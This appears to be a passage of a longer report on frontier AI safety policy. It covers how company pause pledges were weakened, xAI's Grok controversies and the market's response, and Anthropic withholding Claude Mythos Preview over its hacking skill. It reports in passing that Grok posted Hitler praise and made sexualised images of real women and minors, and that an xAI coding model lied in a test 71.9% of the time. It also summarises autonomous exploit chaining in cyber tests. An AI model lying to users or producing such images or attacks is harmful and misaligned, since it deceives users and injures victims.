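The scores also don't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. OpenAI had already brought in outside testers for GPT-4 and published a system card before it signed the White House commitments. Some of the highest scores may reflect companies promising to continue what they were doing. Testing this would require comparing each company's practices before and after it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet each part of it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments, so the format is practical, but an outsider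 would still have to check the claims.

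## Company safety frameworks: how pause pledges spread and were weakened

Anthropic adopted a safety framework in September 2023, promising to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Eight months later, 16 companies agreed in Seoul to publish such frameworks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Meta published theirs within a year and a half of Anthropic's. By the end of February 2026, Anthropic had made its promise depend on what its rivals did, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their frameworks.

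### How the first framework worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Each level set the safeguards required for models with a given degree of dangerous ability. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

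Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying the model, it had to have leading experts try, and fail, to get past the safeguards and obtain information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. A stolen model is dangerous even if its developer never releases it, so the pledge covered training as well as release. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

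The tests had to provide a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. It wanted the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. If danger begins at 60 units, the tests should trigger at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units, just short of the trigger, would be tested again at just under 40, still well below 60.

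If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too sensitive, it could resume training after writing a better one. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that point, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

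In a footnote meant to avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic had to publish any change before it took effect.

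### The "race to the top"

Anthropic hoped that other developers would copy the policy. It calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have an incentive to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them. Amodei says the incentive comes largely from hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. In a late-2026 essay quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that once a few recruits have done so, "other companies become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

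The best evidence for this claim is how soon the other frameworks appeared. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight.

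The dates also fit other explanations. METR, then called ARC Evals, was developing responsible scaling policies and had advised Anthropic on its policy, so other companies could have taken the idea from METR. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and Meta published one a week before the Paris summit, which was the deadline agreed in Seoul. Government pressure probably explains those two dates better than competition for staff does.

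Anthropic reports that some companies, which it does not name, have adopted filters similar to its own for bioweapons requests. This is better evidence than a published document because filters cost money, though any developer has its own reasons to avoid helping with an attack.

Mowshowitz doubts that recruits' statements are reliable, because someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its values. His larger objection is that Anthropic tries to influence its rivals by competing to build more powerful AI, which encourages them to speed up. He thinks even Anthropic's safeguards are far from adequate, so he does not think better safeguards across the industry are worth a faster race. Someone who thinks Anthropic's safeguards are nearly adequate could reasonably disagree.

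### How the pledges loosened

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind, whatever its rivals do |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Publishes its first framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Publishes its first framework |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Keeps the pause but may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without them |
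| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Warns that its use of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them |
| February 2025 | Meta | Publishes its first framework |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |

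Anthropic reversed its position on rivals after 13 months. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that in such a case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

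Anthropic also made smaller changes, each with a plausible technical reason, that together made the policy easier to comply with and a pause less likely. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety margin, because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure, and doubled the maximum time between full rounds of tests to six months. Anthropic (2026), in its published history of the policy, admits that one round had finished three days late and that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish the sixfold margin. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that their security measures did not need to stop sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users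 was the main danger.

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to deploy only models that it rated medium risk or lower once safeguards were in place, and to continue developing only those rated high or lower. OpenAI replaced these rules with a second *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. It wrote in its announcement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

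Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Anthropic's similar footnote was already six months old and looser in some ways. Anthropic could invoke it when a rival was about to build a dangerous system, while OpenAI could invoke its clause only after a rival had released one. Anthropic had also not promised to stay safer than the rival.

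Google DeepMind's first framework committed it to putting deployment or development on hold, or taking other protective steps, if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready. Under the February 2025 version, its response "may" include a hold. Three developers had therefore adopted some form of rival clause within about six months. This fits the prediction, based on Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, that a developer relaxes a safeguard soon after a rival does. It does not prove copying, because all three also faced the same market and lack of regulation.

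### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. That delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and this delay will last until its own safeguards are at least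 as good as theirs.

These promises do not cover Anthropic's most common situation, in which it has close rivals and some of them are less careful. The median lead on Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, so Anthropic probably won't often have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no company could meet the highest security standards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged protection against the most capable states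 "currently not possible".

The ambiguity was a practical problem. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

Competition also mattered. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Brittney Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could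 mean stopping work while rivals continued. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

Karnofsky makes one of the better arguments against an unconditional pledge. If a company must stop when it finds a danger but may continue when it overlooks one, the pledge gives it a reason to prefer weak tests. But Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters against weapons requests. Because the launch could be delayed, staff had a deadline for finishing the safeguards. Independent testing would have reduced the incentive Karnofsky described without removing this deadline.

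Version 3.0 also added some obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous too. In April, Anthropic gave the trust power to approve the choice of outside reviewers and clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit, though any company can do that without a policy.

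Gallagher put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $20 billion shortly after the company dropped a strong pledge, and by the end of October it was $81 billion. If customers rewarded such pledges, Anthropic should have lost business. Buyers may not have noticed the change, or may have cared more about how well Claude wrote software.

### Did all four companies retreat?

According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Their grades should therefore be treated with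 caution, but anyone can check whether a pledge was weakened by comparing versions of the company's policy.

The comparison clearly supports the finding for Anthropic. It supports the word "weakened" for Google DeepMind, which turned a commitment into a possibility. The evidence is more mixed for OpenAI, whose 2025 framework still called for halting development of any model that reached the highest threshold, "critical", until OpenAI had worked out adequate safeguards. The clause about rivals made the framework's other requirements less certain but did not remove them.

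The finding is least clear for Meta. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. But a model counted as critical only if it would *uniquely* make a catastrophic attack possible, so from the beginning the pledge would not have applied if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model. In its summary recommendations, the institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta or OpenAI, to reverse their retreat on pauses.

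### Why a company might make its pledge conditional

Anthropic mainly argues that the public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers, so a pause by one may not make people safer. It wrote that if a careful company stops and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. With a conditional pledge, a company can promise restraint without giving the lead to a less careful one.

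This argument assumes that rivals would continue at about the same speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that they would slow down, and Gan's model predicts that they would partly slow down. The policies provide no evidence either way, because Anthropic changed its pledge before testing it. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The argument is also stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A company that waits three weeks to finish a safeguard might lose sales and its place at the top of a leaderboard, but it would still be a frontier developer.

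To see what conditional pledges can achieve, suppose two companies each have a dangerous model and can either hold it back until the safeguards are ready or go ahead without them. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of Askell and colleagues' conditions for cooperation, except that breaking a pledge now lowers a company's payoff by 2 because it loses trust.

| What the company does | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival goes ahead |
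|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Goes ahead, having made no pledge | 5 | 1 |
| Goes ahead, having pledged to hold back whatever happens | 3 | −1 |
| Goes ahead, having pledged to hold back if its rival does | 3 | 1 |

Without pledges, both companies go ahead. A company with an unconditional pledge always holds back. If its rival has made the same pledge, both get 4, but if the rival has made no pledge, the company gets 0 and the rival gets 5. Anthropic wants to avoid this last outcome. A conditional pledge avoids it by letting the company go ahead without a penalty when its rival does.

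If both companies make conditional pledges, there are two stable outcomes. Both hold back if each expects the other to, since going ahead would bring 3 instead of 4. Both go ahead if each expects the other to, since holding back alone would bring 0 instead of 1. Neither company breaks its word in either case, because the pledges only discourage a company from going ahead while its rival holds back.

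The outcome depends on what each company believes about the other. The penalty for breaking a pledge has the same effect as liability or lost customers in the earlier example, so a company should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If each is 40% confident in the other, both go ahead and get a payoff of 1, although both would have preferred to hold back together. An inspector who raised their confidence to 60% could change the outcome even if the pledges stayed the same.

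The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will hold back. Suppose that any one rival going ahead would spoil the benefit of restraint, and that the developer gives each of four rivals an independent 80% chance of holding back. The chance that all four do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic's condition is demanding in the same way, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model.

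### Who decides whether the condition applies

When one company weakens its safeguards under a conditional pledge, it can also give another grounds to do the same. If Anthropic released a dangerous model with weak safeguards because a rival was close behind, OpenAI could cite that release as a reason to adjust its own requirements. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would limit each adjustment, but it could loosen its requirements again if Anthropic did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic says it cannot make. He reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its promises.

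Every developer can also argue that it adds little risk on its own. If five developers each contribute a fifth of the danger, each can honestly describe its share as small, even though the total danger stays the same.

The companies also judge for themselves whether their conditions apply. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell and "will have to use our best judgment". It has committed to huge payments for chips and servers, which gives it a strong financial interest in concluding that it does not have to wait. Its board and trust could object, but they would rely largely on evidence about rivals that Anthropic's own staff had collected.

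Gallagher describes disputes over simpler rules that suggest how such judgements might go. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on harmful aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet this requirement. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

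Google released an update to its Gemini 3 Deep Think mode the same month. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when a model improves materially, but Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model. It later said it had run further tests and found the update safe. In 2025, xAI set a limit of 50% on how often a deployed model could lie in a particular test, and a week later released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

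In each case the company interpreted its own rule so that it could release the model. Gallagher is a critic of the industry, and these cases do not show how often companies follow their frameworks without dispute. But the rules concerned each company's own model, which it could examine freely. Judging whether a rival's safeguards are good enough is harder, because the rival keeps most of the evidence private.

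Independent auditors could help, but Gallagher argues that they would achieve little if companies continued to write the standards. Anthropic and OpenAI publish legally oriented frameworks alongside their voluntary ones, and she considers Anthropic's legal framework much weaker than its voluntary policy. She points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. The policy analyst Dean Ball has responded to such proposals by arguing that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A conditional pledge needs a referee with a more limited role, who has access to several companies and can tell each whether the others are doing their part. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's clause gives anyone outside the company that role.

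## xAI's Grok: whether the market punishes weak safeguards

When no outside body checks safety pledges, a developer that does less on safety than its rivals suffers only if customers, partners, investors or staff react. The trust hypothesis predicts that they will. xAI is a useful test because it has often published less about safety than other leading developers, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's latest index gave it an F. Musk founded xAI in 2023. It merged with his social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. It became SpaceXAI in July and now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

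### A late framework and a missing system card

In Seoul, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published only an eight-page draft (512 Pixels, *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*). Critics complained that the draft lacked specific safeguards and covered only models not yet in development (TipRanks, *xAI misses deadline for AI safety framework amidst criticism*). xAI then missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). It published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late. The framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" (xAI, 2025), so it commits the company to little.

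xAI had already released Grok 4 on 9 July, without a system card. The day before, Grok had praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please", but he and his team did not mention the episode in their hour-long launch demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

On 12 July, xAI blamed the posts on some of Grok's prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The software developer Simon Willison had already written that such mistakes "do not build developer trust". Willison (2025) also relayed another programmer's objection. Ian Bicking argued that a small change of prompt does not push other models into racism. If Bicking is right, the prompt exposed a weakness that better training or testing would have removed.

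Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI for the missing system card. Boaz Barak of OpenAI noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek all published such reports, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. OpenAI and Google had also released models that spring without promptly publishing reports. But *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described system cards as an industry standard, so xAI had at least broken a custom. It is debatable whether xAI had also broken a promise. It had not signed the White House commitments, and the Seoul commitments, which it had signed, call for public reporting but do not require a report with every launch.

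xAI published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the release. Public criticism may have helped, but xAI also needed the document for business customers. Microsoft, which sells Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, refers buyers to it.

xAI published its later model cards more promptly. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated a week before Google's cloud service began to offer that model. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared on 12 August 2026, the day of the model's release, although its changelog shows that xAI corrected several test results, including those on self-harm, five days later. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes its primary purpose as detailing what the model could do. xAI had also rewritten its framework at the end of 2025 to comply with a new Californian law, so the improvement cannot be credited to market pressure alone.

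### The image episode and who acted first

In March 2025, xAI let users upload a photograph to Grok and ask for changes. On X, anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Journalists reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs on request, and such requests became a craze in late December.

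The research group AI Forensics studied Grok's images from the week of 25 December and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of these people, 81% appeared to be women and 2% to be 18 or younger. The 2% is only a rough guide to how many were children, because Google's Gemini model estimated the ages and the youngest group included some adults. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

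xAI had few people working on the problem. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. X also had a legal duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess the risks of its service, but its three annual reports left Grok out, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". In November, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company had described filters that rejected requests for such material. Either the filters did not cover image editing on X or users got past them.

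Victims and journalists complained first, but X announced no restrictions until regulators stepped in.

| Date (2026) | What outsiders did | What X or xAI did next |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers reported the images to prosecutors | Announced no restriction |
| 5 January | The British media regulator, Ofcom, gave X four days to explain its safeguards; the European Commission called the images illegal | Limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers on 9 January |
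| 10–14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations | Announced on 14 January that Grok on X would no longer put real people in revealing clothes |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocked Grok | Promised to remove certain tools and regained access on 21 January |
| January to October | Ofcom asked for changes to the separate Grok app and website | Restricted revealing images of real people, and later pornography for British users |

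Several governments were acting at once and press coverage was heavy, so nobody can tell what produced the change of 14 January. The evidence from Malaysia and the Philippines is clearer, because both restored access only after the company had made or promised changes. In October, Ofcom credited its talks with SpaceXAI for the restrictions on the separate Grok service, although gaps in British law had prevented it from investigating how people made illegal images there. Ofcom, like any regulator, has an interest in claiming such successes, but the company had little other reason to add restrictions for Britain alone.

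Private companies with power over Grok did much less. Three American senators and a group of campaigners asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. They seem to have failed, since the Grok app was still running in March, when xAI limited its image generator to subscribers. Advertisers and payment companies did not start a boycott on their own. In the most serious cases, however, British law lets a regulator ask a court to order them to withdraw from a platform, as Mann (2026) explained in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*.

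Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued on 15 January, and the city of Baltimore and three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March.

X said that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. In January, xAI said it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people and stopped users from making such images where they were illegal (The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, but many complaints were about images of children in bikinis or transparent clothes.

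The restrictions only partly worked. The first left free image editing available elsewhere on X and in the Grok app. Reuters found that even after the later restrictions, Grok would produce sexualised images of people when the user said those people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

### What the scandal cost

Subscriptions to Grok and X kept growing, and revenue from them rose by $365 million in 2025 and by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. By the end of March, 1.9 million people were paying for Grok and 4.4 million for X. X may have gained from its first restriction, because Grok told users who wanted images to subscribe.

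Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the same quarter, which is the best candidate for a market penalty. SpaceX blamed the drop on an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. Some advertisers may also have left because of the images, but the total doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, was due to them.

Most of xAI's partners stayed. The US Department of Defense announced a $200 million contract with xAI six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, though it had probably made the decision earlier. Google, a direct competitor, added Grok 4.20 to Google Cloud in April 2026, three months after the image scandal. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year to use its data centres, more than four times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI division. Anthropic was buying computing power, not Grok, but the payments help fund a rival whose safety practices an Anthropic researcher had called reckless.

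SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February valued xAI at $250 billion, compared with about $113 billion when xAI and X merged just over ten months earlier. These valuations are weak evidence of what investors thought of the scandal, because Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. SpaceX's listing in June is better evidence, because outside investors bought shares at a valuation of $1.77 trillion after SpaceX had warned them that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into the images. SpaceX had also listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as a risk, as PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* reported. But investors were also buying a satellite internet business and, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) argued, a stake in Musk's plans for growth.

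The clearest cost is legal. SpaceX set aside roughly $530 million for probable losses in lawsuits, only partly because of Grok's images, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*. The whole reserve equals about six days of the company's AI investment, which totaled $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

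Fines could be larger, since Ofcom can take up to 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue. If it counted all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, the maximum would be $1.87 billion, or about 22 days of the company's AI investment. The European Commission's limit is 6%, or about $1.1 billion. Neither regulator had imposed a fine over the images by early December 2026. The Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, before the image scandal broke. If fines stay small, the threat of losing a whole national market probably gives SpaceX more reason to change Grok than they do.

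Askell and colleagues' argument about third parties explains much of this outcome. Most of the people in the pictures were not Grok customers, so they had no subscription to cancel, and some paying customers wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. xAI entered the market late and needed something to set Grok apart, which fits the prediction that developers that are behind take more risks. But Musk's long-standing dislike of what he considers politically correct AI explains the weak safeguards equally well.

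### Signs that safety affects sales

Business buyers may have been less forgiving than subscribers. Particle.news lists weak business adoption among the investor concerns raised by SpaceX's filing, which is consistent with Willison's remark about developers' trust. xAI's late start may also explain the weak adoption, since it opened its API only in October 2024, years after OpenAI.

Microsoft gave buyers of *Grok 4* the sort of information that Askell and colleagues thought buyers usually lacked. On its sales page for the model, Microsoft says its own tests found *Grok 4* "less aligned" than other models it sells directly through Azure. It warns of a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft still sells the model and leaves customers to decide whether to use it, but a cautious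 bank or hospital can act on the warning.

Insurers could penalize carelessness before anyone gets hurt by charging risky developers more or refusing to cover them. They would need reliable evidence about each developer's safeguards, and a system card published six weeks late is of little use. Without such pricing, a developer pays for carelessness mainly through lawsuits, after the harm is done.

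Staff departures are harder to interpret. All 11 researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026. The trust hypothesis predicts departures after a safety scandal, but SpaceX had just taken over, restructured and audited the company, which could also explain them. In a letter about SpaceX's listing, the SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX had not disclosed enough about the departures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group was concerned about whether the AI business was still worth its stated value.

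Share prices can also show whether investors punish an incident. The usual method is to take the share's return over the following days and subtract the return that the market's movement would predict. If a share that normally moves with the market falls 5% on a day when the market falls 1%, the incident may account for the other four percentage points. xAI had no publicly traded shares in January 2026, so this method cannot measure the effect of the image scandal. Alphabet's fall after Bard's mistake shows that investors can react within a day, but not that they were reacting to poor safety. Usage is no clearer a measure, because publicity about a misbehaving chatbot can also attract curious users, as it may have done for Bing.

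xAI's record is enough to refute the claim that customers and investors always punish weak safeguards quickly. It cannot show how large the penalty usually is, because Grok might have grown faster without the scandals and because xAI is an unusual company. Musk controlled the developer, the social network that gave it an audience and the company that bought it. A developer that depended on cautious business customers and independent investors would have more to lose. Sales of Grok and of similarly capable models on Azure would make a fairer comparison, since buyers there see Microsoft's warning before they choose.

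## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld from general release

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which beat rival models on most published tests, but withheld it from the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept from the public entirely. Anthropic had also held back its first chatbot in 2022, but few outsiders knew about that model. Rivals, customers and governments could all see that Anthropic was withholding Mythos.

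| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin to use an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and limits it to about 50 organisations |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public |
| 2 June | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved users |
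| 12 June | The American government restricts the export of Fable 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restriction |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 blocks attempts to hack infrastructure and questions about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic removed some of these restrictions from Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies, and worked with the American government on its deployment.

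The government's restriction came after Anthropic had ended its own delay, so it was not self-regulation. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a tentative forum post, describes a common hope about AI safety, that a careful company will get well ahead and use its lead to slow down and work on safety. The restriction complicates that hope, because a company does not fully control how it uses its lead if a government can restrict a leading model within three days of its release.

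### Why Anthropic held the model back

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

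The same skill helps attackers and defenders. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps with weak safeguards, and wanted defenders to get a head start. It also had no reliable way to block dangerous requests while allowing legitimate security work. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first and release models like Mythos once the safeguards were good enough. The announcement gave no date for releasing them and no test the safeguards had to pass, so outsiders could not tell when Anthropic had met its condition.

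Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. Version 3.0, which made the company's pause pledge conditional, took effect on the day staff began using Mythos. The framework did require Anthropic to publish an explanation of how any model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk assessment changed that assessment, which covered nothing stronger than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the explanation with the April announcement. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was too late, because some partners already had access. Anthropic confirmed that many of them had been using the model for several weeks. It dated the model's public deployment to 7 April, so the dispute is about whether earlier access for selected partners counted as deployment.

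Six weeks after weakening its pledge, Anthropic held back its best model. This supports its claim that it can still pause when it thinks it should. But the delay was voluntary, so the company could end it whenever it liked. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed the "highly robust safeguards" that a general release would need. It released Fable 5 a week later. It may have been close to finishing the safeguards, or it may have settled for weaker ones than it had in mind. It had also filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June, and GPT-5.5 had been on the market for more than five weeks. Neither fact proves that commercial pressure determined the release date, but no outside body had to agree that the safeguards were ready.

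### What the British tests measured

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the model's abilities, starting with exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

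The harder tests simulated complete attacks. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. A second, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial equipment.

| Model | When AISI reported the result | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | Not completed; 16 steps on average | Not completed |
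| Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 runs; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | April and May | 2 of 10 runs at first, later 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

Shah (2026) reported the results for the newer version in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the lower figure for GPT-5.5 and a 71% success rate on expert-level exercises.

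Ten runs are too few to rank the models precisely. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. The increase from three completions to six could therefore be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that Mythos improved between April and May.

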